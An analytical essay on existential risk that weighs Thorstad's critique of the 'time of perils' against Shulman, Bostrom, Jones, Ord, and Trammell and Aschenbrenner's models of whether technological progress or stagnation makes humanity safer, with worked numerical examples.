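Thorstad's later papers dispute two arguments that AI threatens human existence. He described them in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*. One paper challenges the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI will improve at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He also disputes the claim that AI systems will tend to seek power. He plans to combine these objections with others in a book, *Beyond Longtermism*.

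If Thorstad is right about the singularity, AI is less likely to suddenly bring every other danger under control, and also less likely to cause the catastrophe that pessimists fear most. But AI could make the world safer without a singularity. A system that was somewhat better than human experts at spotting new pathogens or checking compliance with treaties could reduce the risk even if it had improved gradually. Thorstad told Into AI Safety that predictions of slower, more limited growth are a different claim and need a different discussion, so his criticism of the singularity leaves this possibility open.

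### Shulman's reasons for expecting safety

Shulman thinks that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives, for seven reasons quoted in the EA Forum entry. Wealth and technology will protect people from natural disasters. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilization will stop biological threats. Advanced technology will let neutral countries live through a nuclear winter, and cheap local production will let economies regrow after a disruption. Settlements in space will survive disasters that strike elsewhere. AI systems that share human goals will block those that don't. Finally, advanced technology will make policies stable; for example, AI police might enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

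This account is far more specific than the appeal to wisdom, and some of it answers Thorstad directly. Detectors and sterilization, for instance, would work against the engineered pandemics that a Mars colony might not escape. But defenses against particular dangers may not be enough. According to Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, a 2023 report on the time of perils, Ord attributes a risk of about 10% over the next century to AI, 3% to engineered pandemics and another 3% to unforeseen human-made dangers. Even if people eliminated the risks from AI and pandemics completely, humanity could expect only about 32 more centuries if new, unforeseen dangers still carried a 3% risk every century.

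Shulman's case therefore depends heavily on his last reason, because stable policies might control dangers that nobody has thought of yet. He expects the world to move from one situation to another until it reaches a stable one. This has some merit, because stable arrangements tend to last longer than unstable ones. But extinction is also permanent, and the world could reach it first. He would need to show that a safe and stable arrangement is easier to reach than a fatal one.

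### How likely safety has to be

Mathers (2025) asked readers of an online forum, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*? One promising response is that Thorstad's opponents don't need to be confident of safety. Shulman, quoted by Rethink Priorities, puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. He adds that with those odds, civilization's life expectancy is almost as long, on a logarithmic scale, as if safety were certain.

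Thorstad's own model supports this. If existential risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, humanity can expect to survive about 641 centuries, compared with four if the risk stays at 20%. Somebody who gives the safe period a probability of one half should expect about 322 centuries. Somebody who gives it only one tenth should expect about 68, which is still seventeen times as long as with no safe period.

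For the same reason, averaging uncertain risks and treating the result as a constant is misleading. Suppose every century carries the same risk, which is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The average is about 10%, and at a constant 10% humanity could expect nine more centuries. But there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1%, in which case humanity could expect 999 more, so the overall expectation is about 500.

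Rethink Priorities, a research organization that compares ways of doing good, examines a popular version of the hypothesis, in which AI is the main danger and a well-designed AI then removes the other dangers. It argues that even a 10% chance that this is right could justify great efforts, given how many future lives are at stake. But the full argument may need as many as 18 premises about the present danger, AI's ability to reduce it, the value of the future and the correct moral theory. Rethink Priorities assigns no probabilities to these premises, but considers it reasonable to have low credence in the whole argument. It warns that anyone who relied on this version alone would have to let probabilities below 1% guide their decisions.

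A long list of premises can easily produce such a number. If 18 independent premises each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 1.8%. At 75% each, it would be 0.6%. The actual premises surely depend on one another, and Rethink Priorities allows that some may be unnecessary, so these figures are only an illustration. Several premises are also irrelevant to stagnation. Humanity could become safe even if the future were terrible for animals, and even if it were wrong to value a future by adding up the lives in it. The chance that the danger will end is therefore higher than the chance that the whole argument is sound.

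Some of the ways Rethink Priorities thinks the hypothesis could fail do matter for stagnation. AI might make people richer without making them safer, or speed up dangerous work in fields such as bioengineering. Humanity might also survive the present danger and then face another. In these cases, continued progress would carry all the risks of the time of perils without bringing the safety that was supposed to follow.

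### Stagnation with and without a safe period

Thorstad's models show what is at stake, although his paper is not about the speed of technology. He remarks only in passing that slowing technological growth may be a large part of reducing the risk.

Suppose first that a safe period exists and that humanity needs new technology to reach it. Every century of stagnation then adds a century to the peril. If the risk during the peril is 20% a century, lengthening it from two centuries to ten lowers the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 11%. If the risk afterward is 0.1% a century, the same delay shortens humanity's expected future from 641 centuries to 111. A permanent halt shortens it to four centuries. A ten-year pause lowers the chance of reaching safety by only about 2% in relative terms.

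If there is no safe period, stagnation doesn't lower humanity's chance of long-run survival, because catastrophe is certain on every path. But this alone is no reason to halt technological progress. If the risk will be 20% a century whatever people invent, a halted society and an inventive one can both expect four more centuries, and people in the inventive one will probably live better. Halting helps only if new technology would make the world more dangerous than it is now. Thorstad's remark about the power of future technology suggests that it would, but his case against the time of perils doesn't depend on this.

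Where technology increases the danger, stagnation can give humanity much more time. If further progress would soon raise a constant hazard from 0.1% a year to 0.5%, halting it would lengthen humanity's expected future from about 200 years to 1,000.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that progress can shorten a civilization's life in this way even when the civilization manages its risks as well as it can by its own standards. In their second model, people choose how much consumption to give up for safety. If extra consumption stays attractive as they grow richer, they never give up enough, and the hazard levels off above zero. The parameter γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, and the simulation sets it at 1.5. If γ were 0.5 and nothing else changed, their formula would give an eventual hazard of 0.5% a year. A society that halted at the simulation's present hazard of about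 0.1% a year would last roughly five times as long as one at that level. The richer society would not see its short life as a mistake, because it discounts the future by 2% a year and prefers the extra consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favors values of γ above 1, for which the hazard falls fast enough to allow long-run survival.

### Acting on the hope of safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a reply to Thorstad that doesn't depend on how likely safety is. In their simplest model, the speed of technological progress affects long-run survival only if advanced technology will eventually be safe, so someone who cares about long-run survival should act as if it will be.

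Within that model the reasoning is valid, but it treats all doomed futures as equally bad. A patient with a disease that may be incurable could reason the same way about a drug that cures some people and kills the rest early. The patient should take the drug if the disease can be cured, and will die anyway if it can't. But most patients would still want to know how much sooner the drug might kill them.

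Thorstad's Time of Perils model exposes the same weakness. Its risk never falls to zero, even after the perilous period, so catastrophe is eventually certain on every path. Someone who cared only about surviving forever would therefore have no reason to prefer 641 expected centuries to four. Anyone who finds that absurd already cares about how long humanity lasts, and so has to consider that further progress might shorten that time as well as lengthen it.

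Suppose a person cares only about how many of the next thousand years humanity survives. This person lives at level 1 of the earlier worked example and can either continue or halt permanently now. Continuing means a century at a hazard of 0.1% a year, another at 0.3%, and then level 3, which the person knows will either be perfectly safe or carry a hazard of 0.5% a year for ever. For various periods, the table gives the number of years humanity can expect to survive and how likely a safe level 3 must be for continuing to become the better choice.

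| Years that count | Halt now | Continue, and safety comes | Continue, and it doesn't | Chance of safety needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 500 | 393 | 374 | 277 | halting is always better |
| Next 1,000 | 632 | 710 | 305 | 81% |
| Next 10,000 | 1,000 | 6,742 | 307 | 11% |
| Next million | 1,000 | about 670,000 | 307 | 0.1% |

The person who values the next thousand years should continue only if safety is at least 81% likely. Thorstad thinks no one is entitled to nearly that much confidence, and Shulman is willing to assert only 50%. The threshold would be lower if the unsafe future were less dangerous. If the hazard there returned to 0.1% a year instead of rising to 0.5%, a 54% chance of safety would be enough. Someone who counts only the next 500 years should halt even if safety is certain, because the safe years come too late to make up for the dangerous century before them.

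The hope of safety is much more persuasive to people who value a longer future. Someone who values the next ten thousand years needs only an 11% chance of reaching safety, which even a skeptic might grant. For a million years, one chance in a thousand is enough, and for someone who counts all future years equally, any chance is enough, however small. But a person who continues on a chance of one in a thousand is almost certainly giving up about 700 years of expected survival for nothing. Rethink Priorities warns about this kind of reliance on small probabilities, and a person who rejects it elsewhere has the same reason to reject it here.

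## The case for halting, when discovery itself is the danger

In the worked examples so far, danger depends on how long humanity spends at each level of technology. A discovery can also be dangerous in itself, however quickly people move on from it. If most existential risk comes from discoveries, a society that stops making them avoids most of the risk, and the case against stagnation is much weaker.

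### Bostrom's urn

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilization that invents it, either invariably or by default. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy. People can't put balls back, so if the urn contains a black one and they keep drawing, they will eventually reach it.

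Suppose one invention in a thousand would destroy humanity. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving the next hundred inventions, a 37% chance of surviving the next thousand, and less than a 1% chance of surviving the next five thousand. Inventing more slowly would postpone the catastrophe, but each invention would be just as dangerous. If people stopped inventing for good after the first hundred, their chance of survival would stay at 90%, as long as nothing they had already invented could still destroy them.

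Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear physics. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom imagines that a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass had been enough. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, might have kept the secret for a while, but others would have discovered it, and before long any science student could have built a bomb. Every large population includes a few people who would commit mass murder whatever the consequences for themselves, and they would have destroyed many cities.

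The discovery in this story creates a new state risk, because the danger lasts as long as people can build the bombs. Halting physics beforehand would have prevented that risk, but halting it afterwards would have left people with bombs that were easy to build and without any defense that further research might have produced.

An accident during an experiment is a purer case of transition risk. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American bomb project, worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the air or the oceans. Calculations indicated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 confirmed them. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom observes that if the atmosphere could have caught fire, and this had been as easy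 to overlook as the lithium's contribution, life on Earth would have ended in 1945.

A black ball need not cause an existential catastrophe. Bostrom counts as "devastation" anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, and humanity could recover from many such disasters. He also leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

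He rejects a general halt. He uses "technology" broadly enough to include ideas and institutions, so a halt would mean ending almost all invention everywhere, which he considers unrealistic. He adds that a halt would itself be an existential catastrophe, by which he means lost potential rather than extinction.

Besides worldwide policing and stronger global governance, Bostrom favors holding back the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for making bombs easier to build. This approach requires people to predict whether a technology is dangerous before they discover it, like guessing a ball's color before drawing it. In Bostrom's adjusted version of the image, some balls have a texture that hints at their color, and elastic bands connect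 others, so that drawing one pulls out several more. When useful technologies are tied to dangerous ones in this way, a selective halt works badly, and the case for a general halt is strongest.

### When a planner would stop

In *Life and Growth* (circulated in 2011, published in a journal in 2016), Jones asked whether a society should keep making discoveries forever if each carries a tiny chance of killing a huge number of people, or eventually decide that it is rich enough and stop. Jones found that under many standard assumptions about people's preferences, safety eventually outweighs growth, and the best growth rate sometimes falls to zero.

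Trammell and Aschenbrenner restate the model using a hazard of k × v/A a year, where v/A is the proportional growth rate of technology and k sets how dangerous discoveries are. If k is 0.1, a 1% advance in technology carries a risk of about 0.1%, whether it takes a month or a century. As soon as progress stops, the hazard is zero. A planner weighs the risk of each advance against the lasting rise in consumption it brings. If γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, is above 1, the planner stops for good at the level

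A = [(k + γ − 1)/k]^(1/(γ − 1))

where A is measured so that life is only just worth living at a consumption level of 1.

The planner stops because staying alive becomes more valuable as people grow richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, where γ is 1.5 and A is now about 9, a year of life is worth about four times a person's annual consumption, so a permanent 1% rise in consumption justifies up to a 0.25% risk of catastrophe. Once people consume four times as much as today, a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, and another 1% rise justifies a risk of only 0.1%.

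With these values, the stopping point depends heavily on k:

- If k is 0.01, each doubling of technology carries a 0.7% chance of catastrophe. The planner stops at about 290 times today's level, after running a total risk of about 5.5%.
- If k is 0.1, each doubling carries a 7% chance. The planner stops at about four times today's level, after running a total risk of about 13%.
- If k is above 0.25, the planner stops immediately.

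The planner's patience does not change the stopping point. Extra consumption would benefit people throughout the future, and a catastrophe would take that future from them, so discounting the future reduces the gain and the loss equally.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, similarly asks under what conditions rapid progress in artificial intelligence should continue or stop, since AI might speed up innovation but might also cause human extinction. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat the risk in this model as essentially the same as in the earlier one. Stopping at a finite level is again the best choice.

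Jones's planner accepts some risk for the sake of wealth. In his models, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would stop at once, however small k was. In the state-risk model, the same person would never have a reason to slow down. The conclusions are opposite because a halted society is perfectly safe in Jones's models but doomed in the state-risk model.

### How the danger depends on speed

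Trammell and Aschenbrenner go on to ask what happens if the danger of a discovery depends on how fast discoveries come. They let the hazard rise with the speed of progress, v, raised to a power ζ (the Greek letter zeta). Each unit of technology takes 1/v years to develop, and the hazard during those years is proportional to v^ζ, so the unit adds a risk proportional to v^(ζ−1). Without any safety policy, the cumulative risk is

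X = ∫ k × A^α × v^(ζ−1) dA

where α allows later discoveries to be more or less dangerous than earlier ones. The table shows what happens if a society doubles its speed.

| ζ | Hazard per year | Time taken | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | half | 0.71 times as high |
| 1 | 2 times as high | half | unchanged |
| 2 | 4 times as high | half | 2 times as high |

Faster progress therefore lowers the cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. A value of 1, which Jones's models imply, is natural if the risk from each experiment does not depend on what other experiments are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a frontier virology laboratory as an example of transition risk, and a virus can escape from one laboratory whether or not another is operating. If ten such laboratories opened in the same year and inspectors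 could not keep up, ζ would be above 1. If an alarm at one laboratory made all the others more careful, ζ might be below 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate ζ.

Safety policy can still make faster progress less dangerous in the model. If faster progress raises the hazard, a planner who is already giving up some consumption for safety will give up more. A brief acceleration then lowers the cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), where β measures how strongly the hazard responds to these sacrifices. With the simulation's values (β = 2 and γ = 1.5), the threshold rises from 1 to 5.

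This result depends on protections that many experiments can share. Monitoring wastewater for new pathogens costs the same whether one laboratory or ten might release something, so it is cheaper to run the experiments at the same time and monitor for a shorter period. But ten laboratories need ten sets of safety equipment whether they work at the same time or in turn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula overstates the savings from sharing, so the high threshold is only weak evidence that rapid progress is safe in practice.

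### Why a halt can be safest when slowing down is dangerous

If all the risk comes from making discoveries, a complete halt is the safest path, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede. They also maintain that faster progress can be safer than slower progress. The claims are compatible because slower progress only delays the remaining discoveries, while a complete halt prevents them.

Suppose ζ is 0.5, the hazard at speed v is 0.001 × √v a year, and the last dangerous discovery is 100 units of technology away. At 1 unit a year, a society gets past it in a century and has a 90% chance of surviving. At a hundredth of that speed, the hazard is only 0.0001 a year, but getting past the discovery takes 10,000 years and the chance of surviving is 37%. A society that halts faces no risk. The very slow society is almost as safe for the first century, with a 99% chance of survival, but it keeps making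 discoveries, so most of its danger comes later.

Only a permanent halt gives this protection. If the halt ends after a thousand years, people have gained a thousand safe years but still face the same discoveries. But when all risk is transition risk, a temporary halt does not lower the chance of long-run survival, and it may raise that chance if people use the time to prepare.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner raise another objection to Jones's conclusion. Without safety policy, their planner stops for good only if ζ is exactly 1. If ζ is below 1, a fast enough burst of progress carries almost no risk per discovery, and if ζ is above 1, the same is true of slow enough progress. Either way, the planner can find a speed at which the next advance is worth the risk. They call the case for stopping "knife-edge" because even the slightest change in ζ removes it.

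This objection works only if choosing the right speed can remove all of a discovery's danger. If even a small part of the danger is the same at every speed, the planner can't reduce the risk per discovery to zero, and will again stop once people are rich enough. Bostrom's urn is an example, because drawing a black ball more slowly doesn't make it less dangerous.

### When progress brings the end nearer

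In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord asks what would happen if all progress, including moral and institutional progress, came one year earlier. His answer depends on what will eventually end humanity's history.

Suppose that humanity has a hundred years left, and that the quality of life will rise steadily from 1 this year to 2 in the last. If an asteroid will end everything on a fixed date, advancing progress by a year replaces a year at quality 1 with another at quality 2. If the end will come from an invention that kills everyone soon after its discovery, the invention also arrives a year early, so humanity loses a year at quality 1 and gains nothing. Ord compares this to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

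We can't tell which case is real from evidence that progress has improved people's lives, because progress might also have been shortening the future without anyone noticing. Ord thinks economists usually miss this problem because they assume an endless future, in which progress can always bring a better year forward. He says this reminds him of a Ponzi scheme in which the debts never come due.

Ord doesn't try to decide which kind of ending is more likely. He lists nuclear war among the endings that faster progress would bring sooner, but this is doubtful. A nuclear war could happen in any year that the arsenals exist. If progress eventually makes them harmless, reaching that point a year earlier removes a year of danger. The idea that faster progress brings the ending sooner fits a single fatal discovery much better than a danger that people live with for decades.

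If there is a fatal discovery ahead, a permanent halt would prevent it, not just postpone it. In the example above, the hundred years of continued progress have an average quality of 1.5, which makes them worth 150 years at today's quality. A society that halted now would exceed that total if it lasted more than 150 years. Ord does not conclude that halting is better. He writes that his argument does not directly undermine the view that progress is better than stasis, even if progress brings the end sooner. In the example, that view would be right if something else destroyed the halted society within 150 years, so the risk of staying at today's level of technology matters here too.

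### Both kinds of danger together

Humanity faces dangers from existing technology as well as from new discoveries. As an illustration, suppose that the state hazard is 0.001 a year and the transition hazard is 0.001 × v² a year, so that ζ is 2. Complete safety is 100 units of technology away, and humanity faces no further danger once it arrives. The journey takes 100/v years, so the cumulative risk is

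X = (0.001 + 0.001v²) × 100/v = 0.1 × (1/v + v)

| Speed (units a year) | Years to safety | State risk | Transition risk | Chance of reaching safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (permanent halt) | never | unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 400 | 0.4 | 0.025 | 65% |
| 1/2 | 200 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 78% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 82% |
| 2 | 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 78% |
| 4 | 25 | 0.025 | 0.4 | 65% |

The safest speed is 1 unit a year. At a quarter of that speed, a society is exposed to existing dangers for too long, and at four times that speed, it creates too many new ones. In either case, its chance of reaching safety is 65%.

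In general, if the state hazard is s and the transition hazard is k × v^ζ, the safest speed is

v = [s/(k(ζ − 1))]^(1/ζ)

provided that ζ is above 1. If ζ is 1 or less and there is any state risk, there is no upper limit, and faster is always safer. How far away safety is does not affect the safest speed, though it does affect the chance of getting there.

The example is consistent with the December 2025 version of the growth paper, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the safest growth rate is typically positive. They also write in the abstract that below this rate there is "no tradeoff between consumption and cumulative risk". In the example, a society moving at half a unit a year could become richer and safer by speeding up.

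Humanity might already be moving faster than the safest rate, so none of this shows that it is moving too slowly. If humanity were moving at 4 units a year in the example, slowing to 1 would raise its chance of reaching safety from 65% to 82%. If the state hazard were a hundred times smaller, the safest speed would be only a tenth of a unit a year, which might look like stagnation to the people living through it.

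The example also assumes that the danger ends after 100 units. If every later discovery were as risky as the earlier ones, a society that kept advancing at 1 unit a year would face a transition hazard of 0.001 a year forever, and eventual catastrophe would be certain. To keep its 82% chance of survival, it would have to stop once it reached safety. Someone who fears dangerous discoveries can therefore accept that halting now would be fatal and still want humanity to halt later, at a safe level of technology.

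As in the earlier example with three levels of technology, a halted society can have better odds of survival for a long time, even though safety lies ahead. If safety is 100 units away, then for the first 200 years the halted society is more likely to have survived than one moving at the safest speed. If discoveries were a hundred times as dangerous, the safest speed would be a tenth of a unit a year, and humanity would need a thousand years to reach safety, with only a 14% chance of getting there. The halted society would then have the better odds for the first two thousand years.

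## Whether richer societies make themselves safer

Anyone who expects the time of perils to end has to explain what will end it. Thorstad doubts that wisdom or space settlement will do so soon. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that people will eventually pay for safety. As a society grows richer, extra consumption matters less to its members and staying alive matters more, so they become willing to give up more of their income to make a catastrophe less likely.

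If they are right, the hazard rises while people are powerful but relatively poor, and falls once they are rich enough to protect themselves. This pattern is called the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in the 1950s that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. The curve adds a reason to fear stagnation, because a society that stopped growing might never become rich enough to make safety a priority.

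### The environmental precedent

Economists first extended Kuznets's idea to pollution. Poor countries grow by burning fuel and clearing land. Once their people are comfortable, another car or a larger house adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose from a ruined environment, so they spend more on protecting it.

Thorstad discusses this precedent in *High risk, low reward* and reports wide agreement that growing wealth will act too slowly to prevent irresponsible damage to the climate, though it may well prevent the most extreme warming, of 10 to 20°C, which might threaten humanity's survival. This modestly supports the existential version, since it suggests that rich societies respond to danger, but late and incompletely.

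There are reasons to expect richer societies to respond less strongly to existential risk than to smog. City smog mostly harms residents, who can vote to reduce it, whereas existential risk created in one country threatens every country, much as one country's carbon dioxide warms them all. Smog is also easy to see and measure. Nobody can observe a hazard of 0.1% a year, so people might have no clear sign that they have spent too little on safety until a catastrophe happens.

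### The first model

Aschenbrenner's original model uses the hazard rate

δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β)

where C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods, and δ̄ is a constant. Safety goods include pollution controls, secure laboratories, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and treaties against their spread. The exponents ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises the hazard and how strongly safety goods lower it.

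If society always devotes the same share of its workers and scientists to safety, C and H grow at the same rate. The hazard then falls toward zero if β is larger than ε, and grows without limit if ε is larger. But Aschenbrenner expects the share to change. If ε is only moderately larger than β, people let the hazard rise while they are poor, and later move workers and scientists into safety fast enough to bring it down. They do this even if they care little about the distant future, because they want to keep enjoying their own increasingly comfortable lives.

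### The 2024 model

The newer model has a single level of technology, A, which grows at a constant rate g and sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume

C = A × x

where x is between 0 and 1. If x is 0.9, they give up a tenth of their possible consumption for safety, perhaps by paying for pandemic detection or by banning profitable but dangerous ways of making things. The hazard rate is

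δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The exponent α measures how much the hazard rises as technology advances when people make no sacrifices. If α is 1, doubling the level of technology doubles the hazard. The exponent β measures how much giving up consumption lowers the hazard. If β is 2, giving up a tenth of consumption lowers the hazard by 19%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that α is above zero, so new technology always adds danger unless people respond. They also assume that β is greater than α. Because x equals C/A, the hazard can be written as δ̄ × C^β × A^(α−β), so a society that kept its consumption fixed and put all further gains into safety would become steadily safer. If β were no greater than α, people could avoid eventual catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall to zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilization. They also require β to be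 above 1, so that the first sacrifices reduce the hazard more than later ones of the same size.

A planner chooses x for the whole world at every moment. The planner wants to maximize people's expected well-being and discounts the future at a rate ρ. Giving up some consumption makes people slightly worse off now, but improves their chance of keeping v, the discounted value of everything civilization can still expect. At first the sacrifice isn't worth making, and x stays at 1. Safety spending begins on the date when

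A^(−(α+γ−1)) = δ̄ × β × v

where γ, as before, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. The left side shrinks as technology advances, because people value extra consumption less and each sacrifice removes more danger. The right side grows, because a richer civilization has a more valuable future. The two sides therefore meet only once.

From then on, the planner balances the cost of a small further sacrifice against its benefit, which keeps the hazard at

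δ = C^(1−γ) / (β × v)

This formula explains why γ decides whether humanity can survive in the long run:

- If γ is above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make life, so v approaches a ceiling. Consumption keeps growing exponentially, the hazard falls exponentially, and the cumulative risk is finite.
- If γ is exactly 1, v grows in proportion to time and the hazard falls like 1/t. That is too slow, and catastrophe is eventually certain.
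- If γ is below 1, v grows as fast as C^(1−γ), so the hazard levels off above zero and catastrophe is again certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner choose 1.5 as their central estimate of γ, drawing on macroeconomics. Such estimates come from how people save, work and handle financial risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use the same kind of utility function to study artificial intelligence, and warn that it is unclear whether a value based on individuals' choices also describes humanity's willingness to risk extinction. The growth model also requires γ to stay above 1 at incomes hundreds of times higher than anyone has studied.

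A γ just above 1 would make survival possible without making it likely. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's other parameter values, a γ of 1.1 would eventually make the hazard fall by less than 0.1% a year, and it would take about 730 years to halve.

### What the simulation shows

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this model with growth and discount rates of 2% a year, α at 1, β at 2 and γ at 1.5. They set today's hazard at about 0.1% a year to match a well-known figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate change. In the simulation, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now. They chose α and β partly to make the illustration clear, so that date is an assumption, not a forecast.

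Solving the model with these values gives roughly the following path.

| Years from now | Possible consumption (today = 1) | Share given up for safety | Actual consumption (today = 1) | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11% |
| 25 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.18% |
| 125 | 12 | 71% | 3.5 | 0.11% |
| 225 | 90 | 92% | 7.6 | 0.07% |
| 325 | 665 | 97.5% | 17 | 0.04% |

Humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. People become much richer even though they eventually give up nearly everything they could consume, because technology grows faster than their sacrifices.

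The simulation gives little support to the expectation that growth will make humanity safe within a few generations. The hazard takes about 130 years to return to today's level, and in the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year, halving about every 170 years. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, and about two-fifths comes more than two centuries from now. Still, Thorstad's criticism of long perils is weaker here than it would be at a risk of 20% a century, because the simulated risk over the next hundred years is about 14% and later centuries are safer.

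Faster progress helps only a little. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine that technology jumps ten years ahead today, which raises the technology level A by 22%. Humanity skips ten years of risk at slightly more than 0.1% a year, so the cumulative risk falls by 0.011. The chance of long-run survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points, from 65% to just under 66%.

A lasting acceleration has a second benefit in this model. People who expect faster growth have a more valuable future to protect, so they may start spending on safety sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress that their argument does not oppose regulating dangerous technology. Growth makes people safer in the model largely because it leads them to adopt severe regulation sooner.

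In the simulation, people spend nothing on safety while the hazard is rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show in an appendix that a small change to the hazard formula removes this odd result. If the first safety measures are extremely effective, spending begins early and grows gradually, and the hazard still rises and then falls.

They also try a formula in which each extra safeguard has an independent chance of stopping a disaster. The hazard then eventually falls by 1% a year instead of 0.4%, so it halves about every 70 years. The curve therefore keeps its general shape under some changes to the formula, but how long the danger lasts depends heavily on which formula is right.

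### If technology stops but people can still buy safety

The earlier proof that a permanent halt in technology is fatal assumed that only technology could change the hazard. In the newer model, people can also lower it by making sacrifices, so a society could protect itself better than it does now even if its technology stopped advancing. How much it would sacrifice depends on how much it cares about the future.

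The table applies the simulation's formulas to a society that halts at today's level of technology and then chooses the best policy for its own discount rate.

| Discount rate per year | Consumption given up | Hazard per year | Average time until catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 0.11% | 930 years |
| 0.1% | 49% | 0.028% | 3,600 years |
| 0 | 83% | 0.003% | 31,000 years |

At a discount rate of 2%, people would never find safety worth paying for, and the hazard would stay at today's level until catastrophe came. This is the strongest support the Kuznets curve gives to the case against stagnation, because a society that stops advancing too early may never become willing to reduce the dangers it faces.

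A more patient society could last more than thirty times as long without inventing anything. It still couldn't make itself permanently safe, because in this formula the hazard reaches zero only when consumption does. The largest sacrifices in the table are far beyond anything a society has tried, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they do show that patience can substitute for much technological progress.

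Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare the effects of growth and patience on the hazard. With the simulation's values, a permanent 1% rise in the level of technology eventually lowers the hazard by about 0.2%, while a 1% proportional cut in the discount rate lowers it by about 0.8%. Growth would have the larger effect only if γ were above 3.

In the model, progress that continues but becomes too slow also ends in catastrophe. If technology grows as a power of time instead of exponentially, the power must be greater than 5 to avoid this, given the simulation's values. A society whose technology improved by the same absolute amount every year would keep getting safer, but not fast enough to avoid catastrophe, because the hazard responds weakly to wealth. Even with perfect policy, technology must advance about 100,000-fold to cut the hazard tenfold, ignoring a small contribution from the rising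 value of the future.

### Whether technology undermines the argument

Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best for the time of perils, but raises several objections to the 2020 model. One is that the model treats consumption as the source of dangers that come mainly from technology. A society could consume very little and still learn how to design a deadly virus.

Thorstad adds that replacing consumption with technology in Aschenbrenner's formula would not be a simple fix, because results proved for consumption need not hold for technology. The economy produces consumption, but it uses technology to produce both consumption and safety.

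The 2024 model largely avoids this objection, because its hazard comes from technology and Trammell and Aschenbrenner prove their results separately for it. But they still assume that β is greater than α, which means people can always keep their present standard of living and use further progress to become safer. Someone who thinks that knowledge of pathogens will advance faster than every defense would reject that assumption, and the model does not show that they would be wrong.

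Thorstad also objects that safety technology can itself be dangerous. His example is asteroid deflection, which Sagan also thought people might misuse. More workers can stockpile food, but they can't stop a large asteroid without new and dangerous technology. Thorstad concludes that shifting workers and scientists toward safety may not reduce the risk and may even increase it.

The asteroid example is weaker than it looks, because the natural danger is so small that a sensible planner could skip deflection and spend the money on something else. The objection is stronger when the danger is large and the defense requires the same knowledge as the attack. Scientists who want vaccines against future pathogens may first have to learn how to make those pathogens, and researchers may need powerful AI systems to find out how to control them.

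The 2024 model includes only the net effect of such side effects. A new technology may produce both a vaccine and a weapon, and α reflects their combined effect. But the model assumes that giving up more consumption always lowers the hazard. If some safety programs backfire, people have to know which ones to avoid, and extra wealth doesn't necessarily give them that knowledge.

The exponents raise a similar difficulty, because α and β may change as technology does. If today's safety measures are weak but mature AI will make future ones extremely effective, economists who measured both exponents today might wrongly conclude that catastrophe is inevitable. They could make the opposite mistake if future weapons are harder to defend against than present ones. People can also make a given level of wealth less risky by changing what they consume, for example by replacing dangerous goods with safe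 ones.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner partly answer this in their appendix, where they let the strength of both effects vary with the level of technology and with policy. They find that the hazard still falls to zero if γ is above 1 and consumption grows without limit, and that long-run survival is possible if consumption grows fast enough. The main condition is that sacrifices must always be at least as powerful in reducing the hazard as technology is in raising it. This condition is more flexible than a claim about two fixed numbers, but it has to hold at every future level of technology and is no easier to check.

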